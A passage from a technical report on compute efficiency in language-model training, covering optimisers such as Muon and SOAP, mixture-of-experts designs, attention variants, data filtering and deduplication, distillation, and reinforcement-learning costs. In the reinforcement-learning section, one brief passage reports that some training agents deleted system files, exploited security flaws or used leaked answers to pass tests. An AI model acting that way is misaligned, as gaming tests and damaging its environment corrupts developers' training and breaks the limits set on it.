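which weakens the dominant directions. If L and R include only the current gradient, the formula gives exactly UVᵀ, so Muon is a version of Shampoo without the long memory.

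SOAP uses L and R to rotate the gradients into a basis where rows and columns are roughly independent. It runs Adam in that basis, then rotates the update back. This needs much more memory, because for a square matrix SOAP stores six matrices of the same size, compared with two for AdamW and one for Muon.

### Weak baselines and shrinking gains

Liu and colleagues trained five dense models with 0.4 to 1.5 billion parameters and found that Muon needed 52% of AdamW's training compute to reach the same loss, a compute multiplier of about 1.9. They tuned the settings for AdamW and reused them for Muon, so the comparison doesn't obviously favour Muon.

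Their fitted curves suggest that Muon's advantage over AdamW shrinks with scale, because loss fell slightly faster with compute under AdamW (as C^−0.054) than under Muon (as C^−0.052). Extending both curves gives a multiplier of about 1.4 at the 3×10²⁴ FLOP that Moonshot later used for Kimi K2, and 1.2 for the 100,000-chip example. These figures are rough. Rounding in the published exponents alone could put the Kimi K2 multiplier anywhere from 1.2 to 1.7.

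Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, suspected that many of the gains reported for new optimisers came from badly tuned baselines. Researchers often compared new optimisers with AdamW run at the settings published for GPT-3. Raising only the learning rate in those settings made AdamW train a 100-million-parameter model up to twice as fast, a gain as large as those reported for many new optimisers.

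Wen and colleagues then tuned AdamW and ten alternatives separately, changing one setting at a time until nothing improved. No alternative was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. The fastest ones, including Muon and SOAP, all used the matrix structure of the model's weights. Their speedup fell to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters, where the Muon model scored no better than the AdamW model on standard tests. From a curve fitted to these results, the researchers predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters and about 20 tokens per parameter.

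In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) offer a different explanation for the decline. They adapted μP to Muon, Shampoo and SOAP and reduced weight decay in proportion to layer width. All three optimisers then stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW in models from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Without these adjustments, the gain quickly vanished as the models grew. The new optimiser can therefore be the badly tuned one, especially in large models, where a full hyperparameter search is too expensive.

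Small tuning errors can hide a small efficiency gain or make one appear where there is none, because under the scaling law of Kaplan and colleagues a 1.1-fold gain in compute efficiency lowers the loss by only 0.5%.

Batch size also affects the ranking of optimisers. Wen and colleagues discuss a competing benchmark in which two modified versions of AdamW beat Muon. The benchmark's most carefully tuned runs used batches of at most 100,000 tokens, while Wen and colleagues used at least 400,000. They think the benchmark's small, noisy batches favoured optimisers that average out noise.

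### Results from larger models

Kimi K2, released in 2025, showed that Muon could train a very large model. The model has 1.04 trillion parameters, of which about 32 billion are active per token, and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without any sudden jumps in loss.

Moonshot needed an extra safeguard to train Kimi K2 with Muon. In an earlier test on a 53-billion-parameter model, the scores that attention uses to compare tokens grew past 1,000, which can make training fail. According to the technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025), this growth is more common with Muon than with AdamW. Moonshot's fix, QK-Clip, shrinks the matrices that produce the scores whenever a score exceeds 100. The developers of GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 have since used Muon too, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*. Its adoption suggests that these companies found Muon worthwhile, but doesn't show how much compute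 it saves.

NVIDIA's experiments are the best published comparison at larger scale. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) trained two mixture-of-experts models, one with 30 billion parameters on 3 trillion tokens and one with 72 billion on 1 trillion, using up to about 5×10²² FLOP. Muon reached a lower loss than AdamW in both cases.

The test scores were less consistent. With the same batch size, the 30-billion-parameter model scored 58.2% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, when trained with Muon and 54.5% with AdamW, but its average coding score was the same with both. The larger model did better in coding with Muon (63.5% against 59.0%) and worse in mathematics (80.8% against 84.0%). However, its Muon run used twice the batch size of its AdamW run and, unlike that run, increased the batch size gradually at the start, so the optimiser may not explain the whole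 difference.

These results are evidence against the idea that Muon's advantage disappears in large models. They don't directly contradict Wen and colleagues' forecast, because NVIDIA trained on far more text per active parameter, and Wen and colleagues found that matrix-based optimisers gained more as the amount of text grew. Khona and colleagues don't give a compute multiplier, so how much compute Muon saves at this scale is still unknown.

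Muon's clearest benefit at scale may be that it tolerates large batches. Khona and colleagues found that AdamW got worse as batches grew, while Muon and SOAP still worked well with batches of up to 100 million tokens. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) had reported a similar advantage. By the batch-size formula given earlier, a run at the critical batch size uses twice the minimum compute. An optimiser that doubled the critical size would cut this to 1.5 times the minimum if the batch size stayed the same. A developer could instead keep the compute the same and use more chips to finish sooner.

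Small tests can miss serious faults in an optimiser, as happened with SOAP. To save time, its standard version updates the rotation only every ten steps or so. In large-batch training, this made the loss of a 621-million-parameter model oscillate, but that model recovered, while an 8-billion-parameter model did not. Updating the rotation at every step, using the latest gradients, solved the problem, and an improved version of SOAP then did slightly better than Muon.

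### The cost of running the optimiser

A compute multiplier based on training steps or tokens leaves out the optimiser's own work. For a square matrix with n rows, five Newton–Schulz rounds take 15 matrix multiplications, or 30n³ FLOP per step. Training that matrix on a batch of B tokens takes 6n²B FLOP, so

extra arithmetic = 5n/B

For Llama 3 405B, with layers 16,384 numbers wide and batches of 16 million tokens, the extra arithmetic is 0.5%. *Dion* (2025) points out that the overhead is higher in real systems, because chips that share a matrix often repeat the same calculation. If eight chips all repeat it, the overhead is 4%.

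AdamW avoids this problem because engineers can divide its work among chips however they like, whereas Muon needs the whole matrix. *Dion3* (2026) attributes Moonshot's success partly to favourable conditions. Most of Kimi K2's matrices are small because they belong to experts, and Moonshot's way of dividing the model already spread them across the chips. NVIDIA's engineers avoid splitting matrices by assigning different layers to different chips.

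With good software, Muon's overhead is small. NVIDIA measured 1,051 trillion FLOP per second per chip when training Kimi K2 with AdamW and 1,029 trillion with Muon, a slowdown of about 2%. The slowdown was about 4% for a smaller model, Qwen3-30B. A slowdown of this size hardly matters against a multiplier of 1.4, but it would take away a good part of a 1.1 multiplier.

The balance can be worse for other kinds of model. *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) compared Muon with AdamW on a type of network used to generate images, with 1.3 to 15 billion parameters. Models of every size learned more per step with Muon, but each step took longer, so AdamW reached some intermediate levels of loss sooner.

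### Mixture-of-experts models

Changing the network can save more than changing the optimiser. In a mixture-of-experts layer, a small component called the router scores the expert sub-networks for each token and sends the token only to the few with the highest scores, so the model can store more knowledge without doing more arithmetic per token.

Estimates of the compute multiplier over a dense model are rough. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* uses 2, a figure from earlier research rather than its own experiments. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 blog post, suggests, on a commenter's advice, raising this to perhaps 3 for refined designs such as DeepSeek-V3.

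Moonshot measured the effect of adding experts by keeping eight active and varying the total number. To reach the same loss, a model with 48 times as many experts as it activates needed 1.69 times less compute than one with 8 times as many, 1.39 times less than one with 16, and 1.15 times less than one with 32. Each doubling of the number of experts thus cut the compute needed by a factor of about 1.2. But the tests used around 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP, thousands of times less than Kimi K2's training, so Moonshot had to assume that the pattern would continue at larger scales.

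These figures count only FLOP. A mixture-of-experts model still has to keep all its parameters in memory, and sending tokens between chips takes time. Suppose the model needs half the FLOP of a dense model but trains at 25% MFU instead of 40%. It then uses 80% as much chip time, so the real multiplier is 1.25 rather than 2. *Kimi K2* also cites the growing complexity of the infrastructure as a reason not to add more experts.

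In a sparse model with 128 experts and six active per token, each expert sees on average less than 5% of the batch, while the layers that every token passes through see all of it. Khona and colleagues argue that those shared layers limit the batch size, which makes an optimiser that tolerates large batches more valuable.

### Attention for long texts

Attention takes more computation per token as the text gets longer. Each layer has several attention heads, which make separate comparisons between tokens. For every token, a head computes a key, which it compares with later tokens, and a value, which holds the information to pass on. When a model generates text, it keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens in memory, in the KV cache.

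Developers have reduced the key-value cache in several ways. Multi-query attention, from 2019, makes all heads share one set of keys and values, which saves a lot of memory but makes the model somewhat worse. Grouped-query attention shares keys and values only within groups of heads, and multi-head latent attention stores them in compressed form. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, these later designs recovered most of the lost quality while keeping memory use low.

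Newer designs shrink the cache further. DeepSeek-V4 alternates between two kinds of compressed attention, one of which merges the cache entries of neighbouring tokens, making the cache a quarter as long. Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4* puts the model's cache at about 2% of the size needed by a common form of grouped-query attention.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 uses Kimi Delta Attention in most of its layers. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* explains that each head stores a single 128 by 128 matrix, which it updates as it reads, instead of a growing cache. The matrix takes up as much memory as an ordinary attention cache for 64 tokens, if each key and value has 128 numbers. It cannot keep every detail of a long text, which may be why designers combine it with some layers of ordinary attention. Moonshot's *Kimi Linear* reports that this combination performed better than ordinary attention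 alone on both short and long texts.

The value of these designs depends on text length. In the 8-billion-parameter model described earlier, comparisons between tokens make up 22% of the arithmetic at 8,192 tokens. The table shows how much a developer would save by eliminating the arithmetic for these comparisons, assuming that it grows per token in proportion to text length.

| Text length in tokens | Share of arithmetic spent on comparisons | Largest possible saving |
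|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 22% | 1.3 times |
| 131,072 | 82% | 5.5 times |
| 1,048,576 | 97% | 37 times |

Most pre-training uses fairly short texts, so a multiplier measured there will be close to one, even for a design that makes million-token inputs practical. A FLOP count also leaves out the memory such a design saves.

A training multiplier leaves out the compute needed to run the model, so it can make a sensible choice look like a mistake. Moonshot gave Kimi K2 half as many attention heads as DeepSeek-V3. Its tests showed that doubling the number would lower the loss by 0.5% to 1.2%, which by Kaplan and colleagues' scaling law is equivalent to using 10% to 27% more training compute. But the extra heads would also increase the arithmetic needed to run the model on texts of 128,000 tokens by 83%. Moonshot kept the smaller number because it expected people to use the model for long tasks.

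### Gains that overlap

Multiplying the gains from separate improvements usually overstates their combined effect, because two improvements may fix the same weakness. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* measured several changes one at a time in small models, including replacing the LSTM with the transformer. The product of the individual gains was 21.7-fold, but all the changes together gave only a 7.9-fold gain.

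The gains from different optimisers overlap in the same way. Wen and colleagues found that, at 1.2 billion parameters, Muon was about 1.1 times as fast as AdamW, but Muon and SOAP were hardly faster than NAdamW, a small modification of AdamW. A developer already using NAdamW would therefore gain little from switching to either.

Some changes to optimisers and architectures may instead strengthen each other. Liu and colleagues found that Muon spread learning more evenly than AdamW did, with the largest difference in the routers of mixture-of-experts models. They suggest that these models could benefit more from Muon than dense models do.

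Training a model with all the changes at once avoids the problem. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* reports that the model, which activates 16 of its 896 experts, was trained about 2.5 times as efficiently as Kimi K2. *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* notes that this figure includes gains from better data and training methods as well as from the new architecture. The combined figure is more useful for estimating progress than a product of separate multipliers, but it doesn't show how much the architecture contributed.

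## Training data: redundancy, selection and synthetic text

Part of Kimi K3's 2.5-fold gain came from better data. Training a model with N parameters takes about 6N FLOP per token, whether or not the model learns anything from that token, so a developer can save compute by leaving out text the model would learn little from.

Text that the model already predicts well teaches it almost nothing. If the model assigns a probability of 99% to the correct next token, the loss on that token is −ln(0.99), or 0.01, and the gradient is close to zero. At a probability of 10%, the loss is 2.3. Both tokens take the same amount of computation. Skipping well-predicted text saves only part of this computation, because identifying it requires the forward pass, which is a third of the work.

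Repeated text can make a model worse. Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, trained models with 34 to 344 million parameters on web text. In each run, 90% of the tokens came from documents that appeared once and 10% from a small pool of documents that appeared many times. In the worst case for the largest model, a run without repeats could have reached the same loss with 67% of the compute. The repeats therefore wasted a third of the compute, whereas they would have wasted only about a tenth if they had taught the model nothing.

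That worst case was about 155 copies of a pool of 4.5 million tokens. A larger pool with fewer copies did less damage, and so did a tiny pool with thousands of copies. This is plausibly because the model uses some of its capacity to memorise the pool. Memorising is hard with few copies, and a tiny pool takes up little capacity. The greatest waste rose with model size, from 19% to 33%, but these percentages come from converting loss to compute with a curve fitted to only six runs.

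### From web pages to training text

Much pre-training text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Developers first extract the text from each page and discard menus, advertisements and code. According to *FLUX* (2026), the extraction program Trafilatura produces cleaner text, while Resiliparse is faster and keeps more of the page, including more clutter.

The next step is deduplication. To find exact copies, software computes a short fingerprint of each document and drops any whose fingerprint has already appeared. This removed about 17% of the documents collected for the open model K2-V2 and left 40 billion, according to *K2-V2* (2025).

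Near-copies, such as two versions of a news story, have different fingerprints. A method called MinHash finds them without comparing every pair of documents in full. The software breaks each document into overlapping sequences of a few tokens, turns each sequence into a random-looking number and keeps only the smallest. For two documents with sets of sequences A and B, the chance that the smallest numbers match equals the overlap between the sets:

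P(match) = |A ∩ B| ÷ |A ∪ B|

Repeating this with, for example, 128 different numbering functions gives each document a signature of 128 numbers. Two documents with an overlap of 80% will match on about 102 of them. For Beam, Reflection used MinHash to find likely duplicates and then a slower comparison of the wording to reject false matches. The *Beam Model Technical Report* says the company still accepted some mistaken deletions so that it could run the process often.

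Developers also have to look for duplicates across collections. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026) describes a corpus from Portugal's web archive that still had 176 billion tokens after deduplication within each collection. Further processing reduced it to 41 billion, largely because the collections overlapped. *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) points out that comparing whole documents also misses text shared by otherwise different pages, such as navigation bars, copyright notices and quotations.

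A stronger model can find redundancy that a weaker one doesn't. Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, compared the gradients that models computed for 1,000 documents and for translations of them. In weak models, a document and its translation produced gradients no more alike than those of two unrelated documents. In stronger models, the gradients pointed in similar directions, so the translation taught the model much of what the original had. They estimate the effective number of documents as

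n_eff = n ÷ (1 + ρ(n − 1)/K)

where n is the number of documents, K is the number of distinct meanings they are drawn from, and ρ measures how similarly the model treats documents with the same meaning. With 100 million of each, the effective number is 91 million if ρ is 0.1 and 67 million if ρ is 0.5. The formula assumes that all meanings are equally common. The researchers also couldn't train models large enough to test it on translations, so they used exact copies instead.

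### Quality filters

Most extracted web text is still spam, lists or fragments. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) measured how much of a Common Crawl sample each of five common filters keeps.

| Filter | What it keeps | Share of text left |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Pages that a classifier recognises as English | 28% |
| Repetition | Pages without many repeated lines or phrases | 45% |
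| Stop words | Pages with at least two common words such as "the" or "of" | 50% |
| RefinedWeb | Pages that pass these and similar rules | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline | Deduplicated RefinedWeb pages with high quality scores | 2% |

The last filter came from DataComp-LM (DCLM), a 2024 project that standardised comparisons between datasets. Everyone selects text from the same pool and trains the same model in the same way, so only the data differs. One setting in *Hubs or Fringes* (2026) trains a 1.4-billion-parameter model on 28 billion tokens. DCLM's quality scores came from fastText, a simple classifier based on words and short phrases. It learned to distinguish ordinary web pages from good examples, which included answers from a Reddit forum for simple explanations. FineWeb-Edu, also from 2024, instead selected pages by their educational value, as rated by a language model.

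*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a successor, BETR, which selects text that resembles test questions. BETR places 10 million web documents and the practice questions from a set of tests in a common numerical space, where texts with similar content lie close together. It scores each document by how close it is to its best-matching question. A fastText classifier then learns to predict these scores and is used to score the rest of the web.

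To compare BETR with other filters, the researchers trained more than 500 models with 10¹⁹ to 10²² FLOP and fitted scaling laws to their test scores. They couldn't use loss, because easy text gives a low loss whatever its quality. BETR had a compute multiplier of 4.7 over unfiltered text, and of 1.8 or 2.5 over DCLM-Baseline, depending on the pool of web pages. DCLM's older filter therefore already had a compute multiplier of about 1.9 to 2.6 over unfiltered text.

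*TBDFiltering* (2026), a successor to FineWeb-Edu's method, reports that Gemma 3 models trained on 172 billion filtered tokens did better on eight tests than models trained on a random selection. The new filter also seemed to beat FineWeb-Edu's, but the two used different language models to rate the pages, so the difference may come from the raters.

### Gains that depend on the test

BETR's multipliers of 1.8 and 2.5 were measured on the same ten tests that the filter targeted. The researchers kept the exact test questions out of the selection, but the filter still favoured text on the same subjects and in a similar style. They also built a version that targeted 39 other tests, and compared the filters on 7-billion-parameter models trained on 1.4 trillion tokens.

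| Filter | Average on the ten standard tests | Average on the 39 other tests |
|---|---|---|
| BETR, targeting the ten | 66.5 | 44.2 |
| BETR, targeting the 39 | 65.0 | 46.4 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 64.8 | 46.3 |

The filter aimed at the ten tests beat DCLM-Baseline by 1.7 points on those tests but was 2.1 points worse on the others. The other version had not targeted the ten tests, so its results on them are the fairest measure of a general gain. It was ahead by only 0.2 points on those tests. On the second pool of web pages, the corresponding lead was 0.7 points.

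Targeting a single test distorts the result further. In a smaller comparison, a filter aimed only at HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, produced the best HellaSwag score. But the model trained on that data averaged 54.1 over all ten tests, compared with 56.0 with no quality filter.

The benefit also varies between tests. Compared with unfiltered text, BETR's multiplier was 10.4 for a set of easy science questions and 1.8 for a test of pronoun meaning, so a researcher could report very different savings from the same dataset depending on the test.

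### Mixture and order

Developers also choose the proportions of web pages, code, mathematics and other sources. They often train small models on different mixtures and use the results to predict the best proportions for a large one. A mixture should be tested on all the abilities the developer wants. In an experiment described below, an older dataset rich in code, patents and scientific papers did worse than a small set of web pages, but the tests were mostly English multiple-choice questions.

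A flat filter keeps every document above a quality threshold and uses each equally often, whereas quality-aware upsampling repeats the best documents more. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that upsampling consistently did better than flat filtering in tests on one-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens. Developers have to remove duplicates first, or accidental copies will change how often each document appears in training.

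Developers usually save some of the best text for the end of training. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes this stage, called mid-training, in which the model trains on a smaller, better mixture of text while the learning rate falls. For OLMo 2, the mixture included selected web pages, instructions with answers, and mathematics. OLMo 2's developers ran the stage several times with the text in different random orders, then averaged the parameters of the resulting models. Mid-training changes both the data and its order, so a better final model doesn't show how much the order contributed.

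### Looser filters for larger runs

A strict filter can leave too little text for a large run. DCLM-Baseline contains about 3.8 trillion tokens, so the 100,000-chip example, which needs 30 trillion, would have to repeat it about eight times. In the BETR experiments, the best filter kept only the top 3% of text at 10²⁰ FLOP, and the fitted trend suggests keeping 30% at 10²³ FLOP.

Mohri and colleagues tested whether large models need quality filters. They took 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, applied the five filters in the table above, and trained models of different sizes for as long as it helped. At low compute, the unfiltered text gave the worst results. For models with at least 330 million parameters that had trained long enough, the unfiltered text gave a lower loss than all five filtered sets. Adding documents with their words shuffled also improved the larger models, perhaps because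 related words still appeared together.

Mohri and colleagues project that, for a full 240-trillion-token Common Crawl pool, unfiltered text would overtake RefinedWeb at about 10³⁰ FLOP, some 2,000 times the compute of the largest known run. That much compute could train a dense model with about 170 trillion parameters on four passes over the pool. The projection is very uncertain because the largest sample they tested was 24,000 times smaller than the pool. It also covers only the pre-training of dense models. Filtering therefore still saves compute today, but a multiplier measured on small models probably overstates the saving for a frontier run.

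### When text is scarcer than compute

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that web text grows by 3% a year while pre-training compute grows fourfold. Under the Chinchilla rule, four times the compute calls for about twice the text. A developer that needs 30 trillion tokens now would need about 240 trillion in three years.

The simplest response is to repeat the text. Research from 2023, summarised in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026), found that about four passes over a dataset were almost as good as new text. Further passes brought meaningful gains until about the 16th and none after the 40th. This fits the harm Chudnovsky and colleagues measured, because training on every document four times gives a model far less opportunity to memorise than training on 155 copies of a few documents.

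With too many passes over the same data, a model overfits, meaning it memorises its training text and gets worse at predicting other text. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) reports that larger models overfit faster, and that raising weight decay to 1.0, ten times the usual value, reduced overfitting by about 70%.

Kim and colleagues asked how much a model could learn from 200 million tokens if compute were unlimited. With ordinary settings, making more passes over the data or adding parameters eventually raised the loss. They then tuned weight decay, learning rate and the number of passes together for each model size. The best weight decay for their larger models was about 30 times the usual value, and with it the loss kept falling as models grew.

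Averaging the predictions of several separately trained models, called an ensemble, reduced the loss further. Each model picks up somewhat different patterns from the same text, so the average is better than any one model's predictions. An ensemble of three models, each with 300 million parameters, reached a lower loss than the estimated minimum for a single model of any size.

| Method, with 200 million tokens | Lowest loss, measured or estimated | Text needed for the same loss |
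|---|---|---|
| Ordinary settings | 3.75 | 1 |
| Strong weight decay, model of unlimited size | 3.43 | 2.29 times less |
| Unlimited ensemble of unlimited-size models | 3.17 | 5.17 times less |

The last two rows are extrapolations. The best ensemble that Kim and colleagues trained had five models with 1.4 billion parameters each and needed 3.75 times less text than training with ordinary settings. The savings were similar with up to 1.6 billion tokens, which is still thousands of times fewer than a frontier run uses.

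The method needs less text but much more compute. If each of the five models made 16 passes, as the researchers' rule for ensembles suggests, together they used about 1.3×10²⁰ FLOP. A Chinchilla-style run on the same 200 million tokens, with a model of 10 million parameters, would use about 1/11,000 as much compute.

Ensembles may already be useful for training on specialised text, which is often scarce. Kim and colleagues trained an existing 3-billion-parameter model further on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight models trained repeatedly on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, compared with 39.2% for one model trained on the full 73 billion tokens.

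Later work makes the extra passes more productive. *q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026) raises and lowers the learning rate repeatedly and saves a copy of the model at each low point. This produces an ensemble without training every member from scratch. Each new copy also learns from the previous copy's predictions. In a test with a 1.8-billion-parameter model and 100 million tokens, the method needed 56 passes to match an ordinary ensemble that had used 256. With 960 passes, it reached a loss that would have taken 12.9 times as much text with nanochat, a simple open training program. The ordinary ensemble had already reduced the text needed by a factor of about 10, so the new method's contribution to the 12.9 is modest.

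Developers would still have to run every member of an ensemble for every user. Kim and colleagues avoided this by having an ensemble of eight models generate text and training a single small model on a mixture of that text and the original. The small model kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement.

### Synthetic text and distillation

Developers also use language models to produce training text, sometimes by rephrasing existing text. Nemotron-CC, a web dataset with 6.3 trillion tokens, includes 1.9 trillion that a model wrote by rephrasing web pages, with the best pages rewritten in five styles. Moonshot rephrased texts on knowledge and mathematics for Kimi K2 and found that this worked better than repeating the originals.

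Rephrased text is still partly redundant. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) estimates how much fresh text each repeated or rewritten token is worth. Kazdan and colleagues measured how quickly documents become similar in meaning as a dataset grows. Similarity began to rise faster than expected in both ordinary web text and a fully synthetic dataset, but the synthetic dataset reached that point at about a tenth of the size.

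In distillation, a new model, called the student, can train on text that its teacher wrote, or on the probabilities that the teacher assigns to every possible next token. The probabilities contain more information than the text. If a sentence could continue with either "car" or "vehicle", a student trained on the probabilities learns that both are likely, even though only one appears in the text.

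DistilBERT, an early example of distillation, kept 97% of the performance of its teacher, BERT, with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% of the training compute, according to Epoch AI. That is a compute multiplier of more than 30 only if BERT's own training is excluded, because training both models took 103% of BERT's compute. If the teacher's compute were divided equally among ten such students, each would account for 13% of BERT's compute.

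The teacher also has to process or write the student's training text. For a teacher with N_T parameters, a student with N_S parameters and D tokens of text from the teacher, the full cost is

total compute = teacher's training + 2N_T·D + 6N_S·D

If the teacher is ten times larger than the student, processing the text with the teacher takes 20N_S·D, more than three times the compute needed to train the student. The usual formula, C = 6ND, counts only the student's training. Analysts often leave out the rest because they estimate compute one model at a time, and a student's developer may not know how much compute the teacher used, especially if another company trained it.

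### Data or algorithms

Beren Millidge argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that forecasters credit algorithms with gains that mostly come from data. His main example was Qwen3, which performs far better than the much older Llama 2 despite having almost the same architecture and training method. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, whereas Qwen3 was trained on huge amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and exam-style questions. Millidge also cited the revenue of two data-labelling companies, Scale AI and Surge AI, which were each earning roughly $1 billion, mostly from AI developers. He offered no measurements. He also said that algorithms such as Muon were starting to matter more. To settle the question, he proposed using the same compute to train models with old and new recipes on old and new data.

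*pretraining progress is mostly data* reports an experiment that combined model recipes and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained models on these combinations with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and measured performance on ten fairly easy tests. At the largest budget, better data gave a compute multiplier of 12.0 and better recipes gave one of 3.7. The product of the two is 44, but changing both together gave a gain of only about 15-fold over the six years, or 1.57-fold a year. The gains overlap, so there is no single correct way to divide the total between data and recipes.

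Hans Gundlach, who co-wrote *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, replies that much of the gain came from how developers used data. His example is the largest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI trained in 2019, probably on about 100 billion tokens. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy later matched its score on the HellaSwag benchmark with fewer than 30 billion tokens from the FineWeb-Edu dataset. However, GPT-2 probably went through a small dataset about ten times, and the model was probably the wrong size for the amount of text, so OpenAI could have saved much of that compute with more text of the same quality. Gundlach guesses that quality alone was worth a factor of 2 to 4, and quality and better use of data together 10 or more at some scales. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives a factor of 8 as a rough guess for the contribution of better data to the 600-fold fall in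 the cost of matching GPT-2.

Repetition probably doesn't explain the 12-fold gain in the newer experiment. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10¹⁹ FLOP needs about 6 billion tokens, fewer than the roughly 9 billion in the 2019 dataset. A more likely problem, which Gundlach also raises about HellaSwag, is that the newer datasets may resemble the tests more closely without being better for everything. He finds Millidge's argument more convincing for specialised tests, such as those of advanced mathematics.

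Gundlach's own results don't show which of the two explanations is right, because they measure loss on a fixed dataset, where better training data would have little visible effect. Epoch AI also notes that some studies tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still found very fast progress, which is hard to explain if distillation and synthetic data account for most of that progress.

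The 12.0 and 3.7 figures may not apply to frontier models either. Large models gain less from strict filtering, while the transformer's advantage over older designs grows with compute. However, the experiment left out synthetic text and material written by paid experts, two of the sources Millidge considers most important.

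## Waste in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own training material, which takes chips much longer than reading the existing text used in pre-training. Reinforcement learning once used little compute relative to pre-training. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) puts the figure for DeepSeek's R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, at 100,000 chip-hours, or 3.75% of its pre-training compute. Beam's reinforcement learning took about 7 million chip-hours, roughly twice as many as its pre-training.

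### One training cycle

In each cycle, the model makes several attempts at every task. A program scores them, for example by checking the final answer to a math problem or running tests on code. Training then updates the model's parameters to make successful attempts more likely and failed ones less likely.

A widely used method called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) compares each attempt with the others at the same task:

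advantage = (score − group's average score) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, each success gets an advantage of 1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, regardless of how much it contributed to the result.

For a model with N parameters and attempts totalling T tokens, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts 2NT FLOP for generation and 6NT for the update. Some developers also run an unchanged copy of the model over the attempts to keep the trained model from drifting too far from it, which adds another 2NT.

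Without that copy, generation accounts for a quarter of the arithmetic, but *DORA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that it takes 50–80% of the time. If it takes 70%, the chips do about a seventh as much arithmetic per second while generating as they do while updating.

### Generating one token at a time

Chips can process all the tokens of a finished attempt together during the update, but during generation the model needs each token before it can compute the next. For every new token, the chip reads each active parameter from memory, two bytes in a 16-bit format, and performs two FLOP with it. That is one FLOP per byte, while a GB200 needs at least 312 to reach its rated speed.

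Chips therefore work on many attempts at once, using each parameter they read for all of them. In theory, a dense model could reach the chip's rated speed with 312 attempts, but only 3% of it with 10. The real speed is lower because the chip also reads each attempt's growing KV cache. *EfficientRollout* (2026) found that this kind of generation took nearly 70% of total training time on average.

### Waiting for the longest attempt

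As short attempts finish, fewer remain to share each reading of the parameters, and some chips run out of work. In the mathematics and production workloads that Hu and colleagues studied, the longest 1% of attempts were more than ten times the median length. *ROSE* (2026) reports that three-quarters of attempts finished within the first 30% of the generation time. Adding chips does little to speed up the longest attempts, because memory speed limits them. Discarding these attempts often means losing the reasoning that the developer most wants the model to learn.

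Agents work through a task by running programs and reading the results, which adds delays outside the chips. *Heddle* (2026) measured a coding agent whose slowest attempt took more than four times as long as the median, and both token generation and tool use varied widely. When *PEARL* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, generation took 81.8% of the time even though it had four times as many chips as the model update.

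The best division of chips also changes during a run. In an agent benchmark described in *Libra* (2026), the average attempt grew from about 2,500 to 11,500 tokens as the model learned, so the division that suited the start of the run no longer suited the end.

Each agent also needs a sandbox, an isolated environment for running software. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes millions of sandboxes running at once. DeepSeek's engineers raised the number of sandboxes one machine could hold without a measurable slowdown from about 1,000 to more than 2,500. Some agents crashed their sandboxes or deleted system files, and others exploited security flaws or found leaked answers. A crash wastes one attempt, but an undetected cheat that passes the tests is worse because the training update then makes cheating more likely.

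### What MFU means here

Published MFU figures for reinforcement learning can differ several-fold for the same run, depending on what they include. According to *Planner-R1* (2025), the training software VERL reports MFU for the update alone. *ThunderSync* (2026) divides the update's arithmetic by the whole cycle's time, including the wait for attempts, but leaves out the arithmetic used to generate them.

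Suppose the same chips handle both generation and the update, generation takes 70% of the cycle, and the update runs at 40% MFU. VERL's method gives an MFU of 40%, and *ThunderSync*'s gives 12%. Counting the arithmetic of both stages over the whole cycle gives 16%. If generation took 90% of the cycle, as it might for long agent tasks, the 16% would fall to about 5%.

Denain and Wu give two ranges, 5–20% in their article's text and 1–10% in its appendix, as inputs to a cost estimate rather than as measurements. The midpoints on a logarithmic scale are about 10% and 3%, so the choice of range changes the estimated cost of a given number of FLOP threefold. The example above fits the higher range better, but slow environments could easily bring a run into the lower one.

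The *Beam Model Technical Report* points out that MFU also doesn't fully describe the speed of asynchronous reinforcement learning, because that speed depends on how quickly finished attempts reach the training chips.

### Tasks that teach nothing

Even a fast cycle can produce no learning. If all the attempts at a task succeed, or all fail, every score equals the average and every advantage is zero. For a task with success rate p and a group of G attempts, the chance of this is

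p^G + (1 − p)^G

The table uses groups of 16. Its last column gives the average information in one right-or-wrong result, which is highest when the outcome is hardest to predict.

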